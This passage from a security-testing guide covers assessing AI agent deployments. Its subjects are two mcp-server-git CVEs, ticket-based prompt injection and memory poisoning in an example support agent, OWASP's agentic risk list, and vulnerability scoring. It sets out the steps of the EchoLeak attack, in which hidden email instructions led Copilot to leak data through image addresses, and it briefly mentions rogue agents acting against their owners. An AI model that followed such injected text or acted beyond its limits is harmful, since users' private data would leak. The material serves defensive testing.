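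Version 2025.12.17, which the official CVE records list as the fix, seems never to have been published on the Python Package Index (PyPI). OSV lists 2025.11.25 as the last affected version and 2025.12.18 as the fix, with no 2025.12.17 in between. GitHub last updated its part of the CVE records on 17 December. Three days later it updated its own advisories, which recommend 2025.12.18 and appear in CIRCL's *GHSA-j22h-9j4x-23w5* (2025) and GCVE's *GHSA-9xwc-hfwc-8w59* (2025).

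The discrepancy doesn't affect detection, because both limits cover the same published versions. It does matter for the repair, because a work order to install 2025.12.17 would probably fail, and someone might close it as impossible.

### Severity and type of flaw

*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, the study of 24 MCP-related CVEs by Xu He and colleagues, labels both flaws Critical. The scores in the records are lower, and they disagree with each other:

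| Source | CVE-2025-68144 | CVE-2025-68145 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, in the CVE record (CVSS 4.0) | 6.3, Medium | 6.4, Medium |
| NVD (CVSS 3.1) | 7.1, High | 9.1, Critical |
| *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* | Critical | Critical |

The NVD's score therefore supports the study's label for the path flaw that GCVE shows, but neither the NVD's score nor GitHub's supports it for the file-overwriting flaw, CVE-2025-68144. GitHub rated the second flaw first. On 18 December 2025 the NVD had not yet analysed it, and its entry held only GitHub's Medium score, according to a copy from GCVE (2025). The NVD's later rating appears on the page of Intruder, a security-monitoring company. If both flaws counted as Medium, the share of Critical or High flaws in the study would fall from 87.5% to about 79%.

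CVSS 4.0 scores harm to the vulnerable product separately from harm to other systems. GitHub assigned all of the harm to other systems, while the NVD assigned it to the server itself. For the path flaw, GitHub also assumed that an attack needs some action by a user, and the NVD assumed that it doesn't. GitHub's assumption fits the example deployment better, because a developer has to assign the attacker's ticket to the agent.

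The description of the flaw matters more to a tester than the label. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* presents CVE-2025-68144 as command injection, in which the attacker adds a command for the shell to run. The official record classifies it as argument injection (CWE-88) and doesn't mention a shell. If the server starts Git directly, as the record suggests, text meant for a shell will have no effect. A tester who tried only shell commands might conclude that the vulnerable version was safe.

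The study and the official record also differ on CVE-2025-68145. The study attributes it to incomplete handling of paths and shows a path that climbs out of the permitted folder. According to the official record, the server did not check the path at all, so an ordinary path to another repository should also work. A defence that blocks only suspicious-looking paths would let that one through.

### Reading a VEX statement

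A VEX statement gives one of four answers for a product and a CVE: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. The answer for the same CVE can vary across a supplier's products. For a flaw in a Go HTML library, Red Hat had marked 520 product entries as not affected, 417 as affected, 290 as fixed and two as under investigation, according to CIRCL data. A tester who knows only the supplier and the CVE number therefore can't tell which answer applies.

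Some of these statements already cover agent components. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-0775* lists an MCP server image in its Ansible automation product as not affected by that CVE. Red Hat has also published a VEX statement for CVE-2025-68145, which GCVE summarises as "known not affected" for one product entry. The example company should not rely on the second statement, because it installed mcp-server-git from the public Python index and the statement covers Red Hat's products.

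A "not affected" statement is most useful when it gives a reason. The supplier may have left out the component, or included it without the vulnerable code. Testers can usually accept either reason after checking the version. Another standard reason is that the product never executes the vulnerable code, which deserves more suspicion for agents. The programmer decides which functions conventional software calls, but an agent's model may call any function that the tool exposes, including one that nobody used during the supplier's tests.

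Testers should also check the date of a supplier's statement, because a product can gain a component after the statement is published. Red Hat's statement for CVE-2025-68145, for example, was current as of 18 December 2025, the day after the CVE record appeared. If the supplier has published nothing, the tester should move on to reachability, since the lack of a statement isn't evidence either way.

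### Reachability in the example deployment

A customer's ticket can exploit either flaw only if several conditions hold, and the tester can check most of them by reading settings. For CVE-2025-68145, the company must have started the server with the repository restriction, and the server's account must be able to open another repository, both of which are true here. The agent must also be able to choose the repository in its tool calls, which the tester can check in the tool's description and the agent's code.

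If the company had started the server without the restriction, CVE-2025-68145 would not apply, because there would have been no boundary to enforce. A scanner that took the setting into account could correctly mark the CVE as unreachable. The agent could still open every repository that the account can read, and upgrading would probably not change that. Testers who find that a CVE doesn't apply should check whether the harm is still possible.

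CVE-2025-68144 can be exploited only if the agent has access to `git_diff` or `git_checkout` and the account has permission to write to the target file. In the example, the company lets the agent use both functions, and the account can write to a folder outside the shop repository.

CISA marked both flaws as automatable, but that rating describes the product in general. Here the attack is slower because the attacker has to wait for a developer to assign the ticket, although a customer who reports a believable bug may not wait long.

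The last condition is whether text in a ticket can make the model produce the harmful call. Testers can't determine this from the settings, so they need to test it.

### Confirming the flaws without causing damage

The testers use the copy that the scope describes, with invented tickets and fake passwords. For each flaw, they first call the Git server directly, so that the model can't affect the result. To check CVE-2025-68145, they request the history of the deployment repository and look for a planted phrase in the reply. To check CVE-2025-68144, they create a worthless file in the writable folder, because a successful attack destroys the target file's contents. They record a hash of those contents, make the call and check whether the hash has changed.

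They then make the same two calls to a separate installation of version 2025.12.18. If the old version accepts the calls and the new one rejects them, the testers have good evidence that they have found the flaws described in the records. If both versions reject the calls, something else may be blocking them, such as the account's permissions, and the testers need to find out what before they report anything.

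Next, the testers write tickets from a customer's account and try each attack 20 times. Suppose that in six of the 20 attempts to extract the planted phrase, the agent posts it from the deployment repository in a comment that the customer can see. Suppose also that all 20 attempts to overwrite the file fail, although the direct call succeeded.

The accurate entry for the overwriting flaw is that the server is vulnerable and the testers did not demonstrate a route from a ticket. Their 20 failed attempts don't show that the flaw is unreachable. If each attempt had an independent 14% chance of success, all 20 would still fail about 5% of the time (0.86 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.05). Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker can keep changing the wording.

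The testers then use the CWE labels to add more tests. The ticket attack on the deployment repository combines prompt injection (CWE-1427) with path traversal and an account with unnecessary privileges (CWE-250). The overwriting flaw is labeled argument injection, so the testers search the company's own code for other places that pass the model's text to a command.

### The finished entries

The company also adds its release-notes agent to the scope. This agent uses its own copy of mcp-server-git 2025.9.25, which contains CVE-2025-68144. The surrounding program refuses every tool call except `git_log`, which lists past changes, and the server accepts input only from that program, so an attacker can't reach either vulnerable function through the agent.

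Each row in the company's test list pairs one component with one CVE. The table below shows three of those rows as columns to keep the cells readable.

| Field | Coding agent, CVE-2025-68145 | Coding agent, CVE-2025-68144 | Release-notes agent, CVE-2025-68144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component and version | mcp-server-git 2025.9.25, confirmed in the running copy | Same | Separate copy of 2025.9.25, confirmed in the running copy |
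| Supplier's VEX statement | None for this package | None for this package | None for this package |
| Reachability | Restriction is on; account can read the deployment repository | Agent can use both functions; account can write outside the shop repository | Program blocks both functions before the call reaches the server |
| Validation | Direct call worked; 6 of 20 tickets leaked the planted phrase | Direct call worked; 0 of 20 tickets changed the planted file | Calls to both functions through the program failed; its log shows that it blocked them |
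| Weaknesses | CWE-22, with CWE-1427 and CWE-250 | CWE-88 | CWE-88 in the server |
| Test case | From a customer's account, a ticket must not make text from the deployment repository appear in a comment | From a customer's account, a ticket must not change a file outside the shop repository | The program must refuse every tool except `git_log` |
| Status | Demonstrated | Server vulnerable, ticket route not demonstrated | Present, unreachable as configured |
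| Action | Upgrade to 2025.12.18 or later; remove the account's access to the deployment repository | Same upgrade; remove write access outside the shop repository | Upgrade at the next routine update |
| Retest when | The upgrade is complete, or the model, prompt or permissions change | Same | Anyone changes the permitted tools, or anything else can contact the server |

After the upgrade, the testers should repeat the direct calls before they return to the tickets. Fourteen of the 20 leak attempts failed even against the vulnerable version, so one failed ticket after the upgrade would be very little evidence that the upgrade worked. If the server refuses a direct call, that is much stronger evidence.

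The details of each fix suggest further checks. The new version follows links before it decides whether a path is inside the permitted repository, so the testers should place a link in the shop repository that points to the deployment repository and confirm that the server rejects it. The fix for the overwriting flaw rejects values that begin with a hyphen and checks that the rest refer to something real in Git. The testers should try both affected functions, then run an ordinary comparison between two versions of the code to make sure the agent can still do its job.

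After the upgrade, a ticket may still cause the model to request the deployment repository, but the server will reject the request. In that case, the company can close the path traversal finding, but the prompt injection finding stays open. The same ticket might work again if the agent later gains another tool that can read the repository.

The release-notes row needs an owner even though it requires no urgent work. Its safety depends on a short list of permitted tools, and a developer who adds `git_diff` to make the notes more detailed would expose the old flaw without installing anything new. If the routine update is done first, adding `git_diff` won't create exposure to this CVE.

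## Agent failures that have no CVE

Upgrading mcp-server-git fixes both known flaws in the example company's coding agent, but one of the harms in the scope doesn't depend on that server. A customer could write a ticket with a false claim about the shop's payment settings, and the agent could save the claim in its shared memory database and repeat it to another customer weeks later. The mistake was the company's decision to pool notes from customers who have no reason to trust each other. The database would have stored and returned text as its developers intended, and the model would have followed its system prompt.

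A deployment-specific failure is harmful behaviour that arises from one organisation's combination of prompts, permissions, memory and tools. A CVE search can't find it, because CVE records describe products and nobody outside the organisation has seen that combination.

### Whose mistake it is

| | Unpatched known flaw | Undiscovered flaw in a component | Deployment-specific failure |
|---|---|---|---|
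| Example | The old Git server lets calls leave the permitted repository | The database has a filter to separate customers, but the filter doesn't work and nobody has noticed | The company never turned the filter on |
| Who else has it | Other users of the affected version | Other users of the component, without knowing it | Only organisations that made the same choice |
| Public record | A CVE record | None yet, but a report could lead to one | None, and none is likely |
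| Who can fix it | The supplier, and then the company by upgrading | The supplier, once someone reports it | The company |

A tester can often tell a component flaw from a deployment-specific failure by installing the component on its own and repeating the action without the model. If a search still returns another customer's notes with the filter on, the tester has probably found a product flaw and should report it to the supplier. The distinction is not always clear, because the CVE rules count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities.

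A company that mistakes its own configuration error for a product flaw may wait for a patch that never comes. If it instead treats a product flaw as its own configuration error, the supplier doesn't hear about the flaw and the supplier's other customers remain exposed.

### Ten risks to consider for every agent

A CVE search returns nothing for these failures, so testers need another way to decide what to include. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) published on 9 December, is a good checklist. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to it, and OWASP says its review board included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

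The descriptions below follow *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario). The last two columns are a judgement for the example deployment, not OWASP's mapping.

| Category | What goes wrong | In the example deployment | Closest CWE entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | A ticket makes the agent do something other than suggest a fix | CWE-1427 |
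| ASI02 Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | A ticket makes the agent pass harmful arguments to Git | CWE-88 for the arguments; none for a permitted command at the wrong moment |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Credentials let the agent act far beyond its task | The Git server's account opens the deployment repository | CWE-250, CWE-862 |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone poisons a component that the agent loads while running | The testers' own substitute server returns hostile tool descriptions | CWE-494 (download of code without integrity check), in part |
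| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads to running code | A ticket makes Git start another program | CWE-78, CWE-94 |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Stored text changes later behaviour | One customer's ticket changes the answer to another | CWE-653, in part |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages misdirect other agents | Not applicable while the company's two agents exchange no messages | CWE-306 |
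| ASI08 Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps and does more harm as it goes | One false note leads the agent to write others | None close |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful | Excluded, because the scope rules out deceiving staff | CWE-356, only if the product fails to ask |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent acts on its own against its owner's wishes, or conceals what it does | The agent ignores its limits while handling an ordinary ticket | None close |

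The scope should list all ten categories, whatever the CVE search returns, with a test for each or a reason for leaving it out, as with ASI07 and ASI09 here. It should also cite the category codes, because the names vary. For example, OWASP's press release calls the first category "Agent Behavior Hijacking".

These categories are risks, not weaknesses such as a missing check, which a developer can repair. Goal hijack, for example, can happen because an attacker hides instructions in a ticket, writes to an unprotected memory store or steals a trusted colleague's account. One weakness can also contribute to many of the risks, as unnecessary privileges do to nearly all ten. A developer who receives a finding labelled only "ASI06" knows what happened but not what to repair, so the test report should also give the CWE number when one fits. For cascading failures and rogue agents, a plain description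 of the setting or design choice is usually more useful than a CWE that fits poorly.

More formal mappings exist. Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* has a separate file that links the agentic list to CWE root causes and confirmed CVEs. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 AI vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, which is more useful to a compliance team than to a tester looking for a mistake in the code.

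Sotiropoulos and colleagues argue that the ten risks on their list are not theoretical, and they name an incident for six of them, including one involving Replit's coding agent under ASI10. But EchoLeak, their example for ASI01, was a demonstration by researchers, so the list is better evidence of what can go wrong with an agent than of how often it does.

### Incident data in the LLM list

OWASP's other list covers applications built on language models in general, and its latest edition, released on 3 August, has some evidence on frequency (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency and supply chain risks. The other six are poisoned data and models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and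 poor handling of the model's output.

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The project's founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of them contained enough detail for its classifiers to sort. Cyber Security News reports that votes still made up about 75% of the ranking and incidents 25%.

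Prompt injection ranks first because of the votes. On incidents alone, it would have missed the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may be true, but labelling could also contribute, because people file many injection flaws under other names.

Failures specific to one agent deployment rarely enter a vulnerability database, so using incidents in the ranking mostly adds weight to product flaws. The database of AI harms may correct this a little, at least for failures that became public.

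Even so, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Its main causes are too many functions, too many permissions and too much freedom to act without approval, and an organisation can introduce all three even when every component works perfectly. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by OWASP (2026), considers excessive agency the risk on which experts and the incident record agree most clearly. This agreement is a good reason to spend test time on what the agent is allowed to do.

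The LLM list also covers some risks that the agentic list doesn't name. One is unbounded consumption, which would include a ticket that keeps the agent working until it runs up a large bill. Testers can find further ideas by searching *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index of more than 7,000 entries with columns for both lists and for CVE numbers. A component search would miss the entries with no CVE number.

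### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, reported that an outsider could extract this data by sending a single email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack, which in outline worked like this:

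1. The attacker sent an email whose instructions seemed to be meant for the human recipient, so Microsoft's injection detector let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about an ordinary work topic that the email also mentioned, and Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and put sensitive text into the web address of an image in its reply. Microsoft's filter for outside links missed the format.
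4. The employee's browser tried to load the image. A rule on the page allowed images only from approved sites, but one approved service, part of Microsoft Teams, would fetch outside addresses on request. The sensitive text reached the attacker's server as part of the address.

Researchers called this a zero-click attack because it didn't require the employee to open the email or follow a link, but the employee still had to ask Copilot a suitable question.

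EchoLeak was partly a product flaw and partly a deployment-specific failure. The gap in the link filter and the overly permissive Teams service were flaws in Microsoft's products, which Microsoft could fix for everyone. But Copilot is meant to read mail alongside private files, and what an attacker could obtain depended on what each customer had let its employees and Copilot see. A company that connects its own agent to a mailbox and displays the replies in a web page may create the same leak, which will not get a CVE.

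Willison (2025), in a note on Ravia's article, describes the general pattern as a system that combines private data, malicious text and a way to send information out. Testers can look for that combination in any deployment. In the example deployment, the private data is the deployment repository, the malicious text arrives in tickets, and information can leave through the comment that customers can see.

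A similar attack, ShadowLeak, affected OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research when a user had connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the outbound request came from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's browser and security logs might contain no trace of it. The paper lists a CVE number for EchoLeak but none for ShadowLeak. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE identifiers for flaws on its own servers, so a buyer who compared the two products' CVE records could easily conclude, wrongly, that Deep Research had no comparable flaw.

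### What customers could learn from the identifier

Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June 2025, after it had fixed the service. In its advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft explained that users didn't need to do anything and that it had published the CVE to provide "further transparency". Customers learned that the flaw had existed, that Microsoft considered it critical and that it knew of no attacks.

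Copilot customers learned little about the flaw from Microsoft's record, which has a one-sentence description and a dash in place of the affected version (GCVE, 2025). They couldn't work out from it how long the flaw had been open, so they couldn't tell which conversations to check. Amazon's record for Kiro Web at least gave the months in which the service was vulnerable.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the flaw's weakness class changed on 20 February 2026 from CWE-77, command injection, to the broader CWE-74, injection. Neither is CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection, so a search for that identifier would miss the best-known indirect prompt injection of 2025. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 and the NVD scored it 7.5, partly because Microsoft assumed that the harm extended beyond the vulnerable component.

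Some of the automatically generated data about the record is misleading for a hosted service. OpenCVE displays a message that the vendor has provided no fix or workaround, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw before publishing the record. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. Its estimate for this flaw rose from about 0.1% in July 2025 to about 7% in November 2026, according to GCVE, even though no vulnerable copy was left to attack by then.

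The discoverers' accounts conflict on whether customers' own settings could have protected them. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack, but Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* says on its question-and-answer page that organisations can label sensitive data or stop Copilot from using external emails. Excluding external emails would presumably have blocked this route but made Copilot less useful. A customer with very sensitive files should therefore test that setting rather than rely on either statement.

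The identifier was mainly useful as a shared name that let customers connect Microsoft's brief notice to Aim Labs' detailed account, which they could use to design tests of their own agents. The identifier didn't show that the problem was over. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another leak, with the same title as the earlier notice and a very similar description. This one required some user action and scored 6.5. The two records don't contain enough detail to show whether the attacks were related.

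### Testing behaviour that varies

A tester can check a link filter with one request because the filter should treat the same link the same way every time. The model's response to an attack like EchoLeak varies between attempts, so one failed attempt proves very little.

The testers should first fix the model version, system prompt, tools and sampling settings to match production, then define success as an action they can observe. To test the example company's shared memory, they might use two tickets per trial. In the first, an invented customer claims that a made-up setting resolves payment errors. In the second, another invented customer asks for help with a payment error. The trial succeeds only if the agent recommends the made-up setting to the second customer.

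The testers should restore the same copy of the memory database before every trial, since notes from one trial could affect the next. They should also record whether the agent saved the false claim and whether it later retrieved it, to show how far each failed attack got.

Suppose none of 60 trials succeeds. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)^60. This equals 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the testers can report a 95% upper confidence bound on *p* of about 5%, but not that the attack is impossible. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 trials without a success.

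A low success rate can still be dangerous, because attackers can try again. If an attack works 1% of the time, its chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The 60 failed trials don't rule out a rate of 4.9%, at which an attacker would have the same chance after only 20 tries. Writing 20 support tickets takes little effort, and a busy company may not notice anything unusual about them.

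The client should decide what attack success rate it can accept before it sees the results. Guilherme Junior includes a red-teaming suite with a threshold for each stage of an attack, apparently the highest success rate it tolerates. The threshold is 5% for injecting instructions and 0% for making them persist. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5% takes at least 59 trials with no successful attacks. No number of trials can show that the rate is exactly zero, so a 0% threshold can only mean that no attack succeeded in the testers' trials.

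### Dependent trials and adaptive attackers

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which they rarely are. If the testers write ten pairs of tickets and run each pair six times, they have 60 results but may have much less information than 60 independent trials would give. In the extreme case, where all six runs of a pair always turn out the same way, they have only ten independent results, and the upper bound rises from 5% to about 26%. Writing many different tickets is better than rerunning a few, although some reruns are necessary to see how much the model's answers vary.

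Dependence between attempts can also make the attacker's 63% too high. If the 1% success rate is an average over 100 companies, one of which is always vulnerable while the other 99 never are, an attacker who tries 100 times against one company chosen at random still has only a 1% chance of success. A rate measured on a public benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the danger in one deployment.

Adaptive attackers, who change their methods after each failure, are a more serious problem for the upper bound because it covers only attacks like those the testers tried. In Ravia's account, the first working version of EchoLeak needed the employee to click a link. The researchers then tried an image that loaded by itself, but the page blocked it. They got around the block first through SharePoint, which required the employee to accept an invitation, and then through the Teams service, which required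 no action from the employee. Testers who only repeated the blocked image 60 times would have reported a reassuring result even though the product was vulnerable.

The researchers also made Copilot more likely to find their email by dividing it into sections on several common work topics. An attacker can therefore raise the success rate as well as make more attempts.

An attacker may be able to practise in private, as IBM's testers found with one coding assistant. Benchmarks are also moving beyond fixed lists of attack texts. *AgentRedBench* (2026), for instance, applies dynamic red-teaming to agents connected to online business software. A client can similarly reserve part of the test for attacks the testers design after seeing the first results.

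In the example deployment, suppose the testers find in the logs that the agent saved the false claim in 22 of the 60 failed trials but never retrieved it for the second customer. They rewrite the first ticket so that the saved note resembles common questions about payments. They then run 30 new trials, and nine succeed (30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 15% to 49% if the trials are independent). The earlier upper bound of 5% was correct for the first set of tickets but far too low as an estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

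The report should list the two results separately, as 0 of 60 and 9 of 30, because the pooled rate of 10% describes neither attack. It should also exclude any trial runs the testers used to choose the new wording. They chose that wording because it worked in those runs, so including them would inflate the success rate.

The attack succeeds 30% of the time, so the company has little to gain from measuring the rate more precisely and should change the design. It could store each customer's notes separately and have the program, not the model, choose which notes to search. The testers could then query the database as the second customer and check that the first customer's notes don't appear. That check doesn't depend on the model, so it doesn't need 60 repetitions. The testers should still rerun the nine successful pairs of tickets, in case the false claim reaches the second customer some other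 way, such as through a cache.

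## Ranking findings and writing risk-register entries

The tests of the example deployment produced four findings: the leak from the deployment repository, the file-overwriting flaw in each of the company's two agents, and the false claim that spread through the coding agent's memory. The company now has to decide what to fix first, who will fix it and how much remaining risk it can accept.

### Four public measures

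| Measure | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe is the flaw technically? | Usually, the organisation's own setup and whether anyone is attacking |
| EPSS | How likely is exploitation within 30 days? | Whether this organisation is a target and what it would lose |
| KEV | Has anyone seen real attacks? | Exploited flaws that CISA has not listed |
| SSVC | What should we do now? | An estimate of probability or cost |

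FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) has a section headed "CVSS Base Score (CVSS-B) Measures Severity, not Risk". The base score, which people usually quote, depends only on features of the flaw. An organisation can add threat metrics, for evidence of attacks, and environmental metrics, for its own circumstances, which changes the label from CVSS-B to CVSS-BT, CVSS-BE or CVSS-BTE. If nobody adds them, the formula uses default values and still produces a complete score. The NVD supplies neither group, so a score copied from there shows only how severe the flaw is in general. A test report should print the label beside the score.

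EPSS is better than CVSS at separating the few flaws that attackers will probably use from the rest. According to *Introduction to EPSS* in the Risk Based Prioritization Guide, a practitioners' resource, CVSS scores cluster at the severe end, while the vast majority of CVEs have a low EPSS score. But EPSS estimates exploitation anywhere in the world. An article from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the one-line description of EPSS "misleading and wrong" because it oversimplifies what the probability refers to. Such a model can be trained only on exploitation that someone has detected, and quiet misuse of one company's agent may never be detected.

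A KEV listing is strong evidence that attackers use a flaw. The Risk Based Prioritization Guide notes that CISA, Gartner and others recommend focusing on known exploited flaws, though very few organisations do. Absence from KEV is much weaker evidence that a flaw is not being exploited, because no authoritative public list includes every exploited CVE.

SSVC leads to a decision instead of a score. For many CVEs, CISA publishes values for exploitation, automation and technical impact. In CISA's version of the method, an organisation adds its own assessment of how much its mission and the public depend on the affected system, then follows a decision tree to one of four outcomes, ranging from "Track" (update on the normal schedule) to "Act" (fix the flaw as soon as possible). CISA's values for the Kiro Web record are therefore only some of the inputs to a decision.

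Ranking flaws by severity can give a different order from ranking them by evidence of exploitation. CIRCL shows a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.5 for the Kiro Web flaw and 5.3 for the one in the REMS chat assistant, so Kiro Web comes first on severity. But CISA knew of a public demonstration only for the REMS flaw, so REMS comes first on evidence of exploitation. A company that uses neither product can ignore both flaws.

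The risk to one organisation also depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw there and what the organisation would lose, so none of these measures is enough to determine it. EPSS and KEV cover only CVEs, so neither covers the example company's memory failure. The company could apply CVSS or SSVC to that failure, but it would have to supply every value itself.

### How permissions change the impact

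CVE-2025-68145, which lets calls reach outside the permitted repository, has the same CVSS 4.0 score, 6.4, wherever the affected Git server runs. If the server's account could open only the shop repository, the flaw would give an attacker no additional access. In the example deployment, the account can also read the passwords in the deployment repository, which could let an attacker into the production systems. If the account could also change code in that repository, an attacker might be able to alter every customer's shop.

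Such differences belong in the environmental metrics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification tells users to consider the importance of the affected system and security controls that limit the consequences. For an agent, this means checking what each tool's account can read, change and send, since the model may combine tools in unplanned ways.

Some restrictions lower the likelihood and leave the impact unchanged. If a person had to approve each comment before customers saw it, fewer leaks would get through, but any leaked passwords would be just as valuable. The company should record the effects on likelihood and impact separately, because a tired reviewer can let the likelihood rise again without changing the impact.

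### AIVSS, a score for agents

OWASP's AIVSS is a scoring system that adds an agent's autonomy, tools and memory to the CVSS score. The current version is 0.8, which Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates to 19 March. OWASP starts from a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and fills part of the gap between that score and 10:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

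AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that someone has validated. The factor sum covers ten characteristics of the agent, each of which the assessor scores as 0, 0.5 or 1. The example company's coding agent might receive these scores:

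| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Execution autonomy | 1.0 | It posts comments in the live tracker without review |
| Tool access | 0.5 | It can read and write, within limits |
| Natural language | 1.0 | Ticket text can lead to tool calls |
| Context | 0.5 | It acts on tickets, notes and code but no wider signals |
| Non-determinism | 1.0 | The same ticket can produce different actions |
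| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show the tool calls but not why the model chose them |
| Persistence | 1.0 | Its notes last from one run to the next |
| Changing identity | 0.0 | It always uses the same account |
| Multi-agent interaction | 0.0 | It exchanges no messages with other agents |
| Self-modification | 0.0 | It has no function for changing its own prompt, tools or code |

The sum is 5.5. For CVE-2025-68145, the uplift is (10 − 6.4) × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 1.9. With no effective safeguards, the AIVSS score is 8.3, which raises the flaw from Medium to High.

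The case for AIVSS is that a CVSS base score doesn't capture how much an agent can do with a flaw. OWASP compares a database flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. The ten factors also cover things an owner can change. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before working on the underlying flaw. This advice suits the example company's memory failure, which has no patch.

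Part of this case is weaker than it looks because CVSS 4.0 already rates harm to other systems. OWASP tells assessors to base those ratings on everything the compromised agent can reach through its tools. The tool factor then counts much of the same access again.

The factors are also subjective, and changing the score for one of them can change a finding's severity rating. In one of OWASP's own examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goals, and the score rises from a CVSS of 2.1 to an AIVSS of 7.1, which is High. OWASP gives the assistant 1.0 for self-modification because it updates its own goals, but the scoring rubric reserves 1.0 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate or execute code. An assessor who chose 0.5 instead would get 6.7, which is Medium.

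AIVSS also compresses scores into a narrower range. In OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS rates three findings Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the AIVSS uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. If a company's own findings shifted the same way, the score would be little help in deciding what to fix first.

Even strong safeguards reduce the score by only a third, so the overwriting flaw in the release-notes agent, with a CVSS score of 6.3, can't fall below 4.2. That is still Medium, although no attacker can trigger the flaw through that agent. Strong safeguards would also reduce OWASP's tool-misuse example from 9.9 to 6.6, which is below its CVSS score of 9.4, even though the method supposedly treats that score as a floor.

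There is little evidence that AIVSS scores predict harm. OWASP describes the lowest mitigation factor as a provisional value that its designers agreed on, and expects to adjust it as organisations report results. It also warns users not to average scores, and not to set priorities based on score differences within a severity band. The overlap with OWASP's Top 10 for agents does not validate the method either, because OWASP derived that list from the AIVSS risk categories.

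For now, the factor scores are worth keeping as notes on a finding, but the final number shouldn't determine the order of repairs. That number would be especially unreliable for the memory failure, because the company would have to choose the CVSS ratings as well as the ten factor scores.

### When small probabilities add up

Suppose a deployment contains 40 CVEs, each with a 1% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. None looks urgent on its own. To find the chance that attackers exploit at least one, the Risk Based Prioritization Guide's *Grouped EPSS* suggests subtracting the chance that they exploit none from 1. Here that is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* on EPSS points out that CVSS scores can't be combined this way because they are not probabilities.

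The calculation assumes that the 40 events are independent, as does FIRST's *What is EPSS?* when it scales EPSS up to a whole network. This assumption often fails. Suppose all 40 flaws are in one product, which attackers target in one month out of ten. Each flaw has a 10% chance of exploitation in that month and none in the other nine. Each flaw still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance that attackers exploit at least one falls to about 10%, because they exploit none of the 40 in the other nine months.

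Dependence can also raise the figure. If attackers stop after exploiting one flaw, the chance could reach 40%, the sum of the separate probabilities. Whatever the dependence, the chance must be between 1% and 40%. A company with many flaws in one product should therefore report a range, or at least state its assumption about dependence.

The 33% figure is the chance that someone exploits at least one of the flaws anywhere, including flaws that nobody can reach in this deployment. It is not the chance that attackers will break into this company. Testers should remove the unreachable flaws before calculating the figure and check whether a single upgrade would remove many of the others.

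The 30-day window causes another problem in a risk register, where people often estimate likelihood over a year. If a flaw's EPSS score stayed at 1% and the 30-day periods were independent, the chance of exploitation over a year would be about 11.5%. *Grouped EPSS* notes that NIST uses similar arithmetic in LEV, its measure of which vulnerabilities attackers have probably exploited already. A company that listed the 1% beside annual figures would understate the chance of exploitation by a factor of more than ten.

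### Speed of exploitation and review dates

Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that Google has seen attackers use multi-agent AI systems to speed up multi-stage intrusions. The report dates from November and concerns real attacks, so it is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration. However, it is one company's view of attackers' methods, and it doesn't show how soon someone will attack a given Git server.

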